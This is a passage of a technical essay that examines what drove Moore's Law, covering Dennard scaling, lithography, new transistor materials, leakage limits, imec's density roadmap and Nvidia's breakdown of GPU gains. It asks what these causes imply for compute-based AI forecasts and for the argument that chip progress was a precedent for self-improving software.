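# What Moore's Law Rests On, and What That Means for AI Forecasts Based on Computing Power

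## What Moore's Law measures and what the question asks

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on an economically made chip doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore put the interval at one year in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) and lengthened it to two years in 1975. The law describes an industry's record and is not a law of physics. It matters to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems need very large amounts of arithmetic to learn, and for decades the price of arithmetic fell as the number of transistors on a chip grew. How long the price can keep falling, and whether to expect something similar in software, depends on what caused the fall. One view is that engineers made the components on silicon chips smaller, a process that has a physical limit and no counterpart in software. The opposite view is that computers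 helped engineers design better computers, and that a similar loop could run again once software writes software.

### The claim of 1965

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors wired together perform a logical operation, and a processor consists of a great many such groups. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon that holds transistors, other components such as resistors and diodes, and the wires between them. Manufacturers make all these parts together, layer by layer, by projecting patterns of light onto a coated disc of silicon (a wafer) and treating the silicon where the pattern falls. One wafer usually yields many chips.

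Moore, who directed research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components it pays to put on one chip. His reasoning amounts to a short formula. Suppose that a finished piece of silicon in its package costs C, carries n components, and works with probability Y(n), the yield. Then:

cost per working component = C / (n × Y(n))

When n, the number of components on a chip, is small, nearly every chip works, and the cost per component falls almost in proportion to 1/n. But one defect can ruin a whole chip, and a chip with more components has more places for a defect. Past some point, the yield falls faster than n rises, so the cost per component goes up. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate n. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make.

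In the article, this cheapest size doubled every year. The article made no claim about the largest chip anyone could build. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components by 1975. That figure is two to the sixteenth power, rounded, which is the result of starting with one component in 1959 and doubling every year. Moore had little evidence for this rate. According to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, he had drawn his line through five points, from the years 1959 to 1964. The article's own numbers also don't quite fit yearly doubling, since going from 50 to 1,000 components in five years takes only a little over four doublings.

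Moore's forecast for 1975 did not require smaller transistors. He calculated that with the tolerances manufacturers already achieved, they could place components two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch. At that density, 65,000 components would fit on about a quarter of a square inch, at a time when wafers measured an inch or more across. Manufacturers still had to pack the components closely, run the wiring in several layers and raise the yield, which he thought would take engineering effort rather than fundamental research. He did discuss shrinking components, but as an answer to the problem of heat, since smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard of IBM later worked out this relation as a rule. Moore also suggested that design automation, software that turns a logic diagram into a chip layout, might keep the cost of designing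 crowded circuits within bounds.

### Five quantities under one name

Since then people have used "Moore's Law" for at least five different quantities. They moved together for long enough that the difference seldom mattered.

| Quantity | What it measures | How it can improve without smaller transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | The count on one piece of silicon | A larger chip |
| Transistors per area | The count on each square millimetre | Tighter layout |
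| Cost per transistor | Manufacturing cost divided by working transistors | Fewer defects, cheaper wafers |
| Speed | Operations per second | Better circuits, more operations side by side |
| FLOP per dollar | Arithmetic per dollar of hardware | Cheaper manufacture, more of the chip devoted to arithmetic, a thinner profit margin |

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Researchers measure AI computation in FLOP. FLOP per dollar is the price-performance of the hardware.

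Any of these can rise while another stays the same. A chip of twice the area holds twice the transistors with no gain in density. Density can double while the cost per transistor stays flat, if the denser wafer costs twice as much to process. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) started from the doubling of transistors every 24 months. He added that the circuits also ran twice as fast because electrons had less far to travel, and concluded that computing power quadrupled. The assumption about speed became unreliable in the mid-2000s, when Dennard scaling ended and smaller transistors no longer brought such gains in speed without extra heat.

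Kurzweil thought the transistor count was too narrow a measure and preferred computational speed per unit cost, which also reflects improvements in how computers are organised, such as caching (keeping data in fast memory close to the processor). He plotted 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century by speed per thousand dollars, and found a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The early machines were electromechanical or used vacuum tubes, so smaller transistors cannot have caused the improvement in those decades. An explanation of the transistor count therefore does not automatically explain the price of computation.

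### Which quantity an AI forecast uses

AI forecasts use FLOP per dollar, or price-performance, because a developer with a fixed budget cares about how much arithmetic the money buys and only indirectly about the number of transistors. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it, which equals spending on hardware time multiplied by price-performance.

Developers also find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute that a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, with hardware held constant. Its sources are various. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, counts as software the training algorithms, improvements made after the main training, better use of computation while a model runs, artificially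 generated training data, and any other gain that needs no additional compute. If algorithmic efficiency is the gain from all this since some reference date, then:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute thus measures a model's training by the number of operations it would have taken with the old algorithms. The forum post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that uses such a unit, the "2020-FLOP".

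Calling all growth in effective compute "Moore's Law" can credit chips with gains that came mostly from spending and algorithms. Suppose that over some years a laboratory increases its spending tenfold, buys hardware with four times the FLOP per dollar, and finds algorithms that need a fifth of the operations. Its training compute grows 40-fold and its effective compute 200-fold. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add, and on a logarithmic scale the hardware gain makes up about a quarter of the total. If price-performance had not improved, effective compute would still have grown 50-fold.

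### What could have caused the doubling

The candidate causes are miniaturisation and new materials, chip design, software tools, and research effort and money. Miniaturisation means making transistors and wires smaller so that more fit on the same area. Together with new materials, it belongs to process technology, meaning the materials, machines and steps used to make a chip. Chip design is the circuit itself, and a better design can fit more transistors into an area or get more computation out of each. Software tools include design automation, which lays out, simulates and checks designs, and the programs that model and control manufacturing. Research effort and money cover the engineers, laboratories and factories. The steadiness of the trend may be evidence for this last cause. The Computer History Museum describes Moore's forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy because the industry treated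 it as a schedule and pressed its technologists to keep to it.

These causes overlap, so their contributions can't be treated as shares that add up to 100 per cent. Smaller transistors and better circuits are changes in the chip, while software and research effort helped produce those changes. For example, an engineer may use a simulation to work out how to halve the size of a transistor, and a company may have paid for that simulation to keep to a schedule. The same gain then counts in full under miniaturisation, software and money.

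The dispute over precedent also depends on the meaning of self-improvement, a process whose output repeatedly raises the rate at which it produces further output. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) explains why the repetition matters with the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. His cumulative earnings after t years are 100,500 × t instead of 100,000 × t, so they still grow linearly. Suppose instead that he holds $100,000 in bonds at five per cent and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest. His holding then grows exponentially, as 100,000 × e^(0.04t), because each gain increases the amount that earns interest. His earnings in the first case follow dy/dt = A, and his holding in the second follows dy/dt = A × y.

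To tell the cases apart, Yudkowsky imagines $10,000 falling from the sky. The recipient's rate of earning rises if he habitually reinvests, but not if he spends everything. A compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) resembles the single bond if it optimises itself once and then cannot improve itself further. Feedback also varies in strength. Someone who reinvests a tenth of one per cent of his earnings has a feedback loop, but one so weak that its effect would take very long to show.

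### Two opposed arguments

The case against treating Moore's Law as a precedent runs as follows.

1. The exponential growth came from shrinking matter.
2. Shrinking matter is not self-improvement.
3. So Moore's Law is no precedent for self-improving software.
4. So forecasts built on its continuation inherit physical limits.

The parts of this argument come from different writers. Yudkowsky calls Moore's Law a red herring for forecasting AI and doubts that the speed or price of computers was what held chip engineers back, which supports the second premise. But he thinks that an AI able to rewrite itself might improve extremely fast. Accepting the third step therefore only removes one historical example and is no reason to rule out self-improving software.

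In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that the best circuits use transistors only about ten times the diameter of a typical atom, that packing more of them into an area raises the risk of overheating, and that new factories cost billions. He concludes that any path to improvement, including in AI, will eventually meet resource and physical constraints. But this treats Moore's Law as a precedent for slowing down. Someone who accepts the third step because chips and software are too different to compare cannot then cite the slowing of chips as evidence that software will slow.

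The fourth step also assumes that nothing takes over when shrinking stops. Kurzweil disagrees. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the growth of computing, as chips had once taken over from separate transistors. In an essay for the OECD, Henry Kressel also accepts that shrinking is nearing its limits, but argues that other innovations continue to make computing systems more powerful. Even if both are wrong, the limit applies to price-performance, so spending and algorithmic efficiency have to be examined separately.

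The opposed argument also has four steps.

1. Engineers need computers to design and make new chips.
2. Better computers let them do this work faster or better.
3. Each generation of chips goes into the computers that help to design the next, so the gain recurs.
4. So Moore's Law was self-improvement all along, and is a precedent for self-improving software.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Tim Tyler says in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that nobody could design a modern processor without computers, and he regards people and their machines together as a self-improving system that already exists. Kurzweil says on the website Edge that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, while for later ones they set some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

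Kurzweil also gave the argument a mathematical form. Let V be computing power per unit cost and W be knowledge about building computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = C₁W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power, dW/dt = C₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W, the equation for compound interest, whose solution is exponential growth. If spending on computation also grows exponentially, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to spending times power, then the growth rate itself rises exponentially. (The solution Kurzweil prints for this case has t squared in the exponent, which grows more slowly than his equations imply.) But Kurzweil assumes the feedback between knowledge and power. A steadily growing research budget could produce the same exponential curve without any feedback, so we can't tell from the curve's shape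 which explanation is right.

*The Curve of Capability*, another forum essay, argues for a milder version: each generation of computers helps to design the next, but the next takes twice as much computing power to design in the same time. On this account, progress would falter without this feedback loop, but the doubling interval never gets shorter because the computing power needed for design grows as fast as the computing power available.

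A defender of the feedback argument can grant that every gain came from smaller transistors. Shrinking a transistor does not by itself make engineers better at shrinking the next one, but the industry may still improve itself if the resulting computers speed its work. The first two premises of the sceptical argument therefore do not imply the third without the further claim that better computers contributed little to the rate of shrinking. We can apply Yudkowsky's test directly by asking how much the doubling interval would change if chip engineers had much better or much worse computers but the same knowledge.

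Those who believe in the loop disagree about what it implies. Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue until progress is too fast for unaided people to follow. Tyler expects no sudden break, because machines have been taking over design work piece by piece and people will drop out of it gradually. If the loop has operated throughout, the historical trend already includes its effect, so a forecaster who extends the trend and then adds acceleration from computers helping to design computers counts that effect twice.

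## Smaller transistors and new materials

From the 1970s to the mid-2000s, making transistors smaller also made them faster and reduced the energy they used. Each round of miniaturisation therefore put more and faster transistors on a chip without, in principle, producing more heat. The speed gains then ended, and the number of transistors per chip has grown more slowly since.

### Why shrinking paid twice

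Nearly all digital chips use MOSFETs (metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistors). In a MOSFET, a silicon channel runs from the source to the drain. The controlling terminal, called the gate, sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. The channel conducts once the gate voltage passes a level called the threshold voltage.

Shortening only the channel makes the transistor turn on at too low a voltage, because the drain's electric field reaches some way into the surrounding silicon and, in a short channel, extends under the gate. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, started from a commercial design in which this effect kept the channel from being shorter than about five micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). To shrink the transistor further, they divided every length, including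 the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage by the same factor, κ. They also multiplied the concentration of doping atoms, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, by κ. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one.

The other properties follow by arithmetic. Here κ is 1.4, the usual step from one generation of manufacturing to the next.

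1. Area: length and width each shrink to 1/1.4, so the area shrinks to 1/1.96, or about half.
2. Current: the charges move at the same speed through a channel 1.4 times narrower, so the current falls to 1/1.4.
3. Capacitance, the charge needed per volt: this is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, or (1/1.96) / (1/1.4) = 1/1.4.
4. Delay, the time needed to move that charge: capacitance × voltage / current = (1/1.4) × (1/1.4) / (1/1.4) = 1/1.4.
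5. Power per transistor: voltage × current = (1/1.4) × (1/1.4) = 1/1.96, or about half.
6. Power per area: half the power on half the area, so no change.

A chip of the same size then holds 1.96 times as many transistors, each able to switch 1.4 times as often, and gives off the same heat. Its capacity for switching rises by 1.96 × 1.4 = 2.74, and the energy of each switching event falls by the same factor. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gets the same result from a formula that also helps to explain what went wrong later:

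power per area = switches per area × capacitance × clock rate × voltage²

With κ = 1.4 this gives 1.96 × (1/1.4) × 1.4 × (1/1.96) = 1.

Under Dennard scaling, each doubling of the transistor count makes circuits 1.4 times faster, not twice as fast, so computing power grows by less than the factor of four that Kurzweil derived. Clock rates roughly doubled with each generation for a time, but Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that they rose much faster than the speed of the underlying switches. This was possible because engineers improved the circuits and divided each instruction into more and shorter steps. The faster clocks also made chips hotter, and power per area rose about 30-fold even though voltages roughly followed Dennard's rule.

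Even voltage fell in step with transistor size for only about a decade. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, chipmakers kept the supply at 5 volts so that new chips would work in existing systems. They could do this because they were moving to CMOS, a circuit style that pairs two opposite types of transistor and draws current mainly when they switch. A CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar one in the older style. Voltage then fell in step with size until the 130-nanometre (nm) generation. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.

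Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors with a κ of five. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the measured curves of the large and small devices nearly coincided. They also found that charge moved about ten per cent less easily through the more heavily doped silicon. Wires scaled badly because shrinking a wire by κ reduces its cross-section by κ² but its length only by κ, which raises its resistance. Signals take as long as before to travel along the wire, while the transistors at either end get faster. The current per unit of cross-section also rises, which can make the wire fail. The small current that leaks through a transistor in its "off" state also did not scale as they wished.

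### Printing smaller patterns

Chipmakers could only shrink what they could print. In lithography, the projection of patterns onto a wafer, the smallest printable feature is:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The feature is half the pitch, which is the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer. The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the illumination, the light-sensitive coating and the mask that carries the pattern. For dense lines in a single exposure, k₁ cannot go below 0.25. Engineers have lowered it towards that limit, partly with software that distorts the mask to cancel blurring.

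Through the 2010s, leading chipmakers printed with ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 193 nm. Filling the gap between lens and wafer with water (immersion) let them raise the numerical aperture to 1.35, above the limit of 1 in air. Dividing the wavelength by the aperture gives 143 nm. Multiplying that by a k₁ of 0.28 gives a smallest feature of 40 nm, and the minimum k₁ of 0.25 gives 36 nm. To print anything denser, chipmakers had to split the pattern across several exposures, which added steps and chances for error.

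Extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth that of the light used in immersion machines. Glass and air absorb EUV, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors. Their aperture is only 0.33, which makes wavelength divided by aperture 41 nm, so the image is only 3.5 times finer at the same k₁. According to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), the machines made by ASML, the only supplier, reach 13 nm, which implies a k₁ of about 0.32. Newer machines with an aperture of 0.55 reach 8 nm. Intel received the first one for research in December 2023, and a production version passed its acceptance tests there two years later. A possible successor with an aperture of 0.75 would print slightly less than 6 nm at the same k₁.

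### New materials and new shapes

As printing got finer, some of the smaller parts needed new materials to work well, starting with the wires. In the late 1990s chipmakers began to replace aluminium with copper. Copper's resistance is more than a third lower, and a strong current dislodges its atoms less easily, so the change reduced the delay and wear that Dennard and colleagues had foreseen in thin wires. But copper contaminates silicon, so each wire needs a lining, which takes up a larger share of the wire as wires get narrower. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reports that the research centre imec expects copper wiring to keep improving until 2028, with ruthenium and other materials replacing it in later generations.

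Strained silicon countered the loss of mobility, which is a measure of how easily charge moves through the channel. From about 2003, manufacturers grew silicon-germanium at both ends of the channel in one of the two transistor types. Its atoms sit further apart than those of pure silicon, so it squeezes the channel's crystal, which helps positive charge move through. Stretching the crystal in the other type similarly helps electrons move. The transistors therefore carry more current at the same size and voltage.

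The gate insulator, made of silicon dioxide, had to become thinner with every generation. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that once the insulator was fewer than about seven atoms thick, electrons leaked through it in significant numbers. In 2007 manufacturers switched to "high-k" materials such as hafnium oxide. The gate's control over the channel depends on the insulator's permittivity (k) divided by its thickness. Hafnium oxide has roughly five times the permittivity of silicon dioxide, so a layer several times thicker gives the same control and blocks the leak.

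Meanwhile, the channels had become so short that the drain's field again weakened the gate's control. Thinner insulators and heavier doping, the remedies of 1974, could do little more to help. Starting in 2012, chipmakers stood the channel up from the wafer as a fin, with the gate on three sides instead of one. This restored the gate's control, reduced leakage, and let the transistor work at a lower voltage. But fins can only be so tall, and fins too close together interfere with one another. Nanosheet transistors, the most advanced in mass production in 2026, replace the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets and wrap the gate around all four sides of each. Designers can also make the sheets wider for more current or narrower to save power.

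The first premise of the sceptical argument, that growth came from shrinking matter, is broadly right about transistor density but leaves a lot out. Copper, strain and hafnium oxide solved separate problems that would have made further shrinking useless, though they did not themselves put more transistors on a chip. Nothing in Dennard's rule guaranteed that engineers would find these solutions in time. The physics explains why smaller transistors were better, but it cannot explain the steady two-year rhythm, which also depended on how engineers found the solutions and what resources they had.

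### Why the voltage stopped falling

The obstacle that ended Dennard scaling was the leak through transistors that are switched off. Charges in the channel have a range of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier that the gate puts in their way. Below the threshold the current therefore falls exponentially and never reaches zero. With the gate at zero volts, the leakage is proportional to:

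10^(−threshold voltage / S), where S is at least ln(10) × kT/q

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature the smallest possible S is about 60 thousandths of a volt. This minimum doesn't depend on the transistor's dimensions, so shrinking the transistor cannot lower it. If one generation reduces the threshold voltage from 0.35 to 0.25 volts, each transistor leaks more than 40 times as much current, and the chip has twice as many transistors.

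Dennard and colleagues saw the problem in 1974 but worried about it mainly for memory chips, which store data as small charges that can leak away. They considered cooling the chip, but charge moves much more easily in cold silicon, and the other relations would no longer have held. In most chips, the leakage was too small to matter for another quarter of a century. Dennard reported in a later paper that it had become significant in fast chips at the 90 nm generation, when supply voltages were between 1 and 1.2 volts.

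Once the threshold voltage could no longer fall, the supply voltage had to stay up too, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues found that the supply fell slowly if at all from the 130 nm generation onwards, and that the slowdown began one generation earlier in the fastest processors. Designers now chose both voltages to balance speed against energy. At the best balance, leakage power is about 30 per cent of switching power, so much of the leakage in fast chips was intentional. The group estimated that in a simple 90 nm circuit, a small increase in speed takes about 60 times as much extra energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Two slow units side by side could therefore do the same work as one fast unit with less energy.

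The formula for power per area shows why clock rates stopped rising. If the voltage is fixed, shrinking transistors by another factor of 1.4 multiplies power per area by 1.96 × (1/1.4) × 1.4 × 1 = 1.96, so each square millimetre produces nearly twice as much heat. Even if the clock rate stays the same, the heat rises by a factor of 1.4. The Shape of Code says that clock rates stopped rising and Dennard scaling ended in 2007, while other accounts put this a year or two earlier. Hafnium oxide also arrived in 2007, but it stops only the current through the gate insulator. Fins and nanosheets reduce the leak between source and drain by bringing S closer to its minimum, but they cannot lower it below that minimum.

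The industry had plenty of warning. A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, cites a 1995 paper in which Davari, Dennard and Shahidi described both leaks and predicted that they would not be much of a problem until 2004. That forecast was nearly right. According to the comment, it was much harder to predict whether someone would find a way around the leaks. Manufacturers did find one for the insulator, but no product in mass production has got around the minimum value of S. A forecaster can therefore be right about a physical limit without knowing whether it will stop progress.

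### The slowdown in energy efficiency

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) found that the amount of computation a machine performs per unit of electrical energy had doubled about every 1.57 years for more than six decades. Jonathan Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD updated this work in *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (Electronic Design, 2016). They found that efficiency improved ten-billion-fold between the mid-1940s and 2000, then grew more slowly, doubling every 2.6 years. Over ten years, the old rate gives a gain of about 80-fold and the new one about 14-fold.

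The end of voltage scaling would produce a slowdown of about this size. If a generation takes two years, ideal Dennard scaling cuts the energy per switching event by a factor of 2.74 each generation, which doubles efficiency every 1.4 years. With the voltage fixed, only the capacitance still falls, and efficiency doubles about every four years. The observed 2.6 years lies in between, presumably because voltages still fell slightly and designers eliminated wasted work. The comparison is rough, since the number of switching events in a computation also changes with the design. The timing also fits, because efficiency began to lag around 2000, about when voltages in the fastest processors did. But the earlier trend began with vacuum tubes, so Dennard scaling can account for only part of it.

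These figures describe machines working at full load. Efficiency in typical use improved faster. For AMD's notebook products, it doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016, according to Electronic Design. Notebooks are idle much of the time, so cutting standby power helps them a great deal. It does little for AI training, which keeps processors busy for weeks, so the slower full-load trend is the better guide there.

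### Transistor density in 2026

Names such as "2 nm" make the remaining room for shrinking look smaller than it is. Each generation of process technology, or node, was once named after a length that had a stable relation to the length of the gate. Fins changed the geometry and ended that relation, and the names are now marketing. Imec's version of the 2 nm node, N2, has gates 48 nm apart and wires 22 nm apart. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* puts the gate pitch of TSMC's older N3, nominally a 3 nm process, at 45 nm, which is tighter than the 50 nm of Intel's 18A, nominally a 1.8 nm process.

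Thorstad's comparison of a transistor to ten atoms has a similar problem. Ten silicon atoms side by side measure roughly 2 nm, which matches the node's name, but the distance between gates is more than twenty times that.

A better measure of density is the smallest area a transistor can occupy, which is the gate pitch multiplied by the wire pitch. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* finds that density by this measure doubled every 2.2 years between 1994 and 2002. The pace eased slightly up to 2009, fins kept the trend going for about another decade, and the 2 nm node confirms a marked levelling off. DonanımHaber reports a different series, in which logic circuit density grew by about 50 per cent a year from 1998 to 2010 and clearly more slowly afterwards. Both series show a slowdown, but it starts at different times.

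The number of transistors per chip has also fallen behind the pace of doubling every two years. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, October 2026) presents the first results from a processor database that Koomey is building with colleagues at MIT. His chart compares the average number of transistors on general-purpose processors from 1975 to 2025 with that pace, and he concludes that Moore's Law is "definitely slowing". This count depends on chip size as well as transistor density. The chart also fits one straight line to all fifty years, so the line gives an average rate and cannot show when the slowdown started.

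The most detailed public plan for the years ahead is the roadmap of imec, a Belgian centre that develops manufacturing processes with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and ASML. The table gives the dimensions that Tom's Hardware reports. The "A" in the node names stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. Designers build logic out of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits of equal height, so gate pitch times cell height is a good indicator of density. The last column is calculated from this product.

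| Node | Expected year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | current | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

A gain of 3.2 times in twelve years is one doubling about every seven years. Moore's rate of one doubling every two years would give a 64-fold gain. Less than half of the planned 3.2-fold gain comes from finer structures. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* explains that cell height is the number of wiring tracks running through a cell multiplied by the distance between them. From N2 to A3, the number of tracks falls from six to three, which by itself doubles the density. Closer gates and closer wires together contribute a factor of about 1.6.

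Imec plans to stack transistors to get down to three tracks. CMOS logic needs two opposite types of transistor, which today lie side by side. A complementary FET, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. According to imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, nanosheets can serve down to A10, while CFETs will most likely enter from A7 onwards and would extend the roadmap to at least A3. The technology is still some way from production. In 2026 imec reported that a new way of contacting the lower transistors from the back of the wafer had raised their survival rate in test structures from 45 to 85 per cent, but a commercial chip needs nearly all of its billions of transistors to work.

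The dates are uncertain as well. Wccftech's *Sub-1nm process node technology won't arrive till 2034* and DonanımHaber describe another edition of the roadmap, in which A7 comes in 2034. DonanımHaber gives 2040 for A3 and an eventual density gain of ten to twelve times, including a factor of about 3.2 from finer wiring. Even if the full gain arrived by 2046, the last date in that edition, density would double only every five and a half to six years.

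Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over when flat ones stopped improving, and imec's plan is a version of that idea. Stacking puts more transistors on each square millimetre, but it doesn't make them faster or reduce the energy they use, as shrinking once did. The heat per square millimetre therefore rises with the number of layers, and the lower layers are harder to cool. Chipmakers are also moving the power supply to the back of the wafer, which frees space for signal wires on the front and reduces the power lost on the way to the transistors. Soft Machines notes that much of the recent improvement in AI chips came from sources other than miniaturisation, such as more efficient number formats.

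### Limits of silicon and limits of physics

Some of the limits in this history applied to only one material. When silicon dioxide could not get any thinner, hafnium oxide replaced it. But the minimum value of S at room temperature applies to any transistor that works by raising and lowering a barrier against charges with thermal energy, whatever the channel is made of. To get below this minimum, engineers would need a switch that works on another principle, or a much colder machine.

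The laws of physics allow computers that use far less energy than today's. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release at least kT × ln(2) of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026) puts today's chips less than six orders of magnitude above this minimum. In slides, Koomey (2010) used the physicist Richard Feynman's estimate that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 10¹¹ from its 1985 level. By 2009, it had improved by a factor of less than 10⁵.

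A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, which would take some 50 years at the current 2.6 years each, but present technology cannot improve that far. Each switching event in a CMOS circuit has to charge wires and gates to a voltage that can barely fall any further. However, Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer erases information, so reversible computing, which avoids erasing it, could in theory go below that minimum.

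The physical limits of CMOS therefore give reason to expect slower progress in chips over the next ten or fifteen years. Over a longer period, progress depends on whether another technology can replace CMOS. Soft Machines suggests that CMOS was so successful that it crowded out the alternatives, some of which might have had significant advantages. A new kind of switch would have to compete with a technology that engineers have been improving for half a century.

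## How much of the gain came from chip design

Even while shrinking transistors worked well, it produced only part of the growth in computing power. Engineers have given very different estimates of how much came from shrinking and how much from chip design, partly because they measured different things.

### Moore's breakdown of 1975

The number of components on a chip doubled about once a year between the first planar transistor of 1959 and the most complex chips of 1975, a rise of roughly 65,000-fold. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) measured two causes. Chip area had increased about 20-fold. Lines had also become finer, from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 micrometres in 1975, and density rises with the square of that change. His fitted trend for the whole period gave a 32-fold increase in density. Together, the two causes account for a factor of 640 (20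 × 32). Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness".

A 65,000-fold rise is 16 doublings. Larger area accounted for 4.3 of those doublings (about 27 per cent), finer lines for 5 (about 31 per cent) and cleverness for 6.7 (about 42 per cent).

Designers gained mostly by using up empty space on the chip. Wiring and isolation, the barriers that stop current from leaking between neighbouring components, took up much of the surface of early chips. Twenty years later, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that new methods of isolation had removed much of the unused area, and that MOS transistors packed more tightly than the older kind. Designers also made each component closer to the smallest size that manufacturing tolerances allowed.

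Not all of this gain was chip design. A new way to isolate components is a change in process technology, and the factor of 100 is a remainder that includes any error in the other numbers. Moore took the total from the trend line, but by his own count his most complex chip of 1975 had about 32,000 components, half of what the line predicted. Using that count reduces the factor for cleverness to about 50 and its share to 38 per cent. Moore said in 1995 that area and finer lines had supplied "more like 60 percent", and that he had settled for half because the data were too rough to insist on the higher figure.

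That chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that passes packets of charge along a row of electrodes. It needs no contacts inside the array, and the electrodes can sit at the minimum spacing, so there was hardly any empty space left to remove. Moore therefore expected at most another factor of four from cleverness. After that, growth would depend on larger chips and finer lines, which together had produced a 640-fold gain in 16 years, or one doubling every 1.7 years. He forecast that the pace might slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

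The familiar two-year version of Moore's Law began as a prediction that one kind of design gain would run out. It ran out sooner than Moore expected. He had allowed five years before the slowdown because he knew that Intel was preparing larger CCD memories. But stray radiation from the packaging corrupted their stored charges, they never went on sale as memories, and growth slowed at once. Over the next twenty years, line widths kept almost exactly to their old trend, chip area grew slightly more slowly than before, and component counts followed the product of the two. The sceptical premise that growth came from shrinking components is therefore much closer to the truth for transistor counts after 1975 than for earlier years.

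### Nvidia's 5,000-fold gain

AI forecasts depend on arithmetic, though, where the balance looks quite different. Nvidia makes the graphics processors (GPUs) on which developers train and run many of the largest AI models. *Hardware for Deep Learning*, by its chief scientist, Dally (2023), compares the peak speeds of single Nvidia chips at inference (running a trained model). The K20X of 2012 performed about 4 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 4,000 trillion, a 1,000-fold gain in ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the B200, with 20,000 trillion, a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. The table gives Dally's factors for this gain, which multiply to 4,800. The last two columns are calculated from them.

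| Source of gain | Factor | Share of the logarithm | Final speed lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32 | 41% | 97% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 30% | 92% |
| Process technology | 3 | 13% | 67% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 8% | 50% |
| Doubled die | 2 | 8% | 50% |

Number format is how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number. The K20X used 32 bits because Nvidia had designed it for graphics and scientific computing, while the B200 can use four. To multiply two numbers, a chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the work grows with the square of their length. In Dally's figures for a 45 nm process, multiplying 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and multiplying 8-bit ones takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much for a quarter of the length. The circuit shrinks by a factor of 12. The energy needed to add numbers or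 move them falls only in proportion to their length. That matters because fetching a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, about 200 times as much as multiplying it.

Three halvings, from 32 bits to 4, would give a 64-fold gain under the square rule. Dally's factor is 32 because the last halving, from 8 bits to 4, only doubled the B200's speed.

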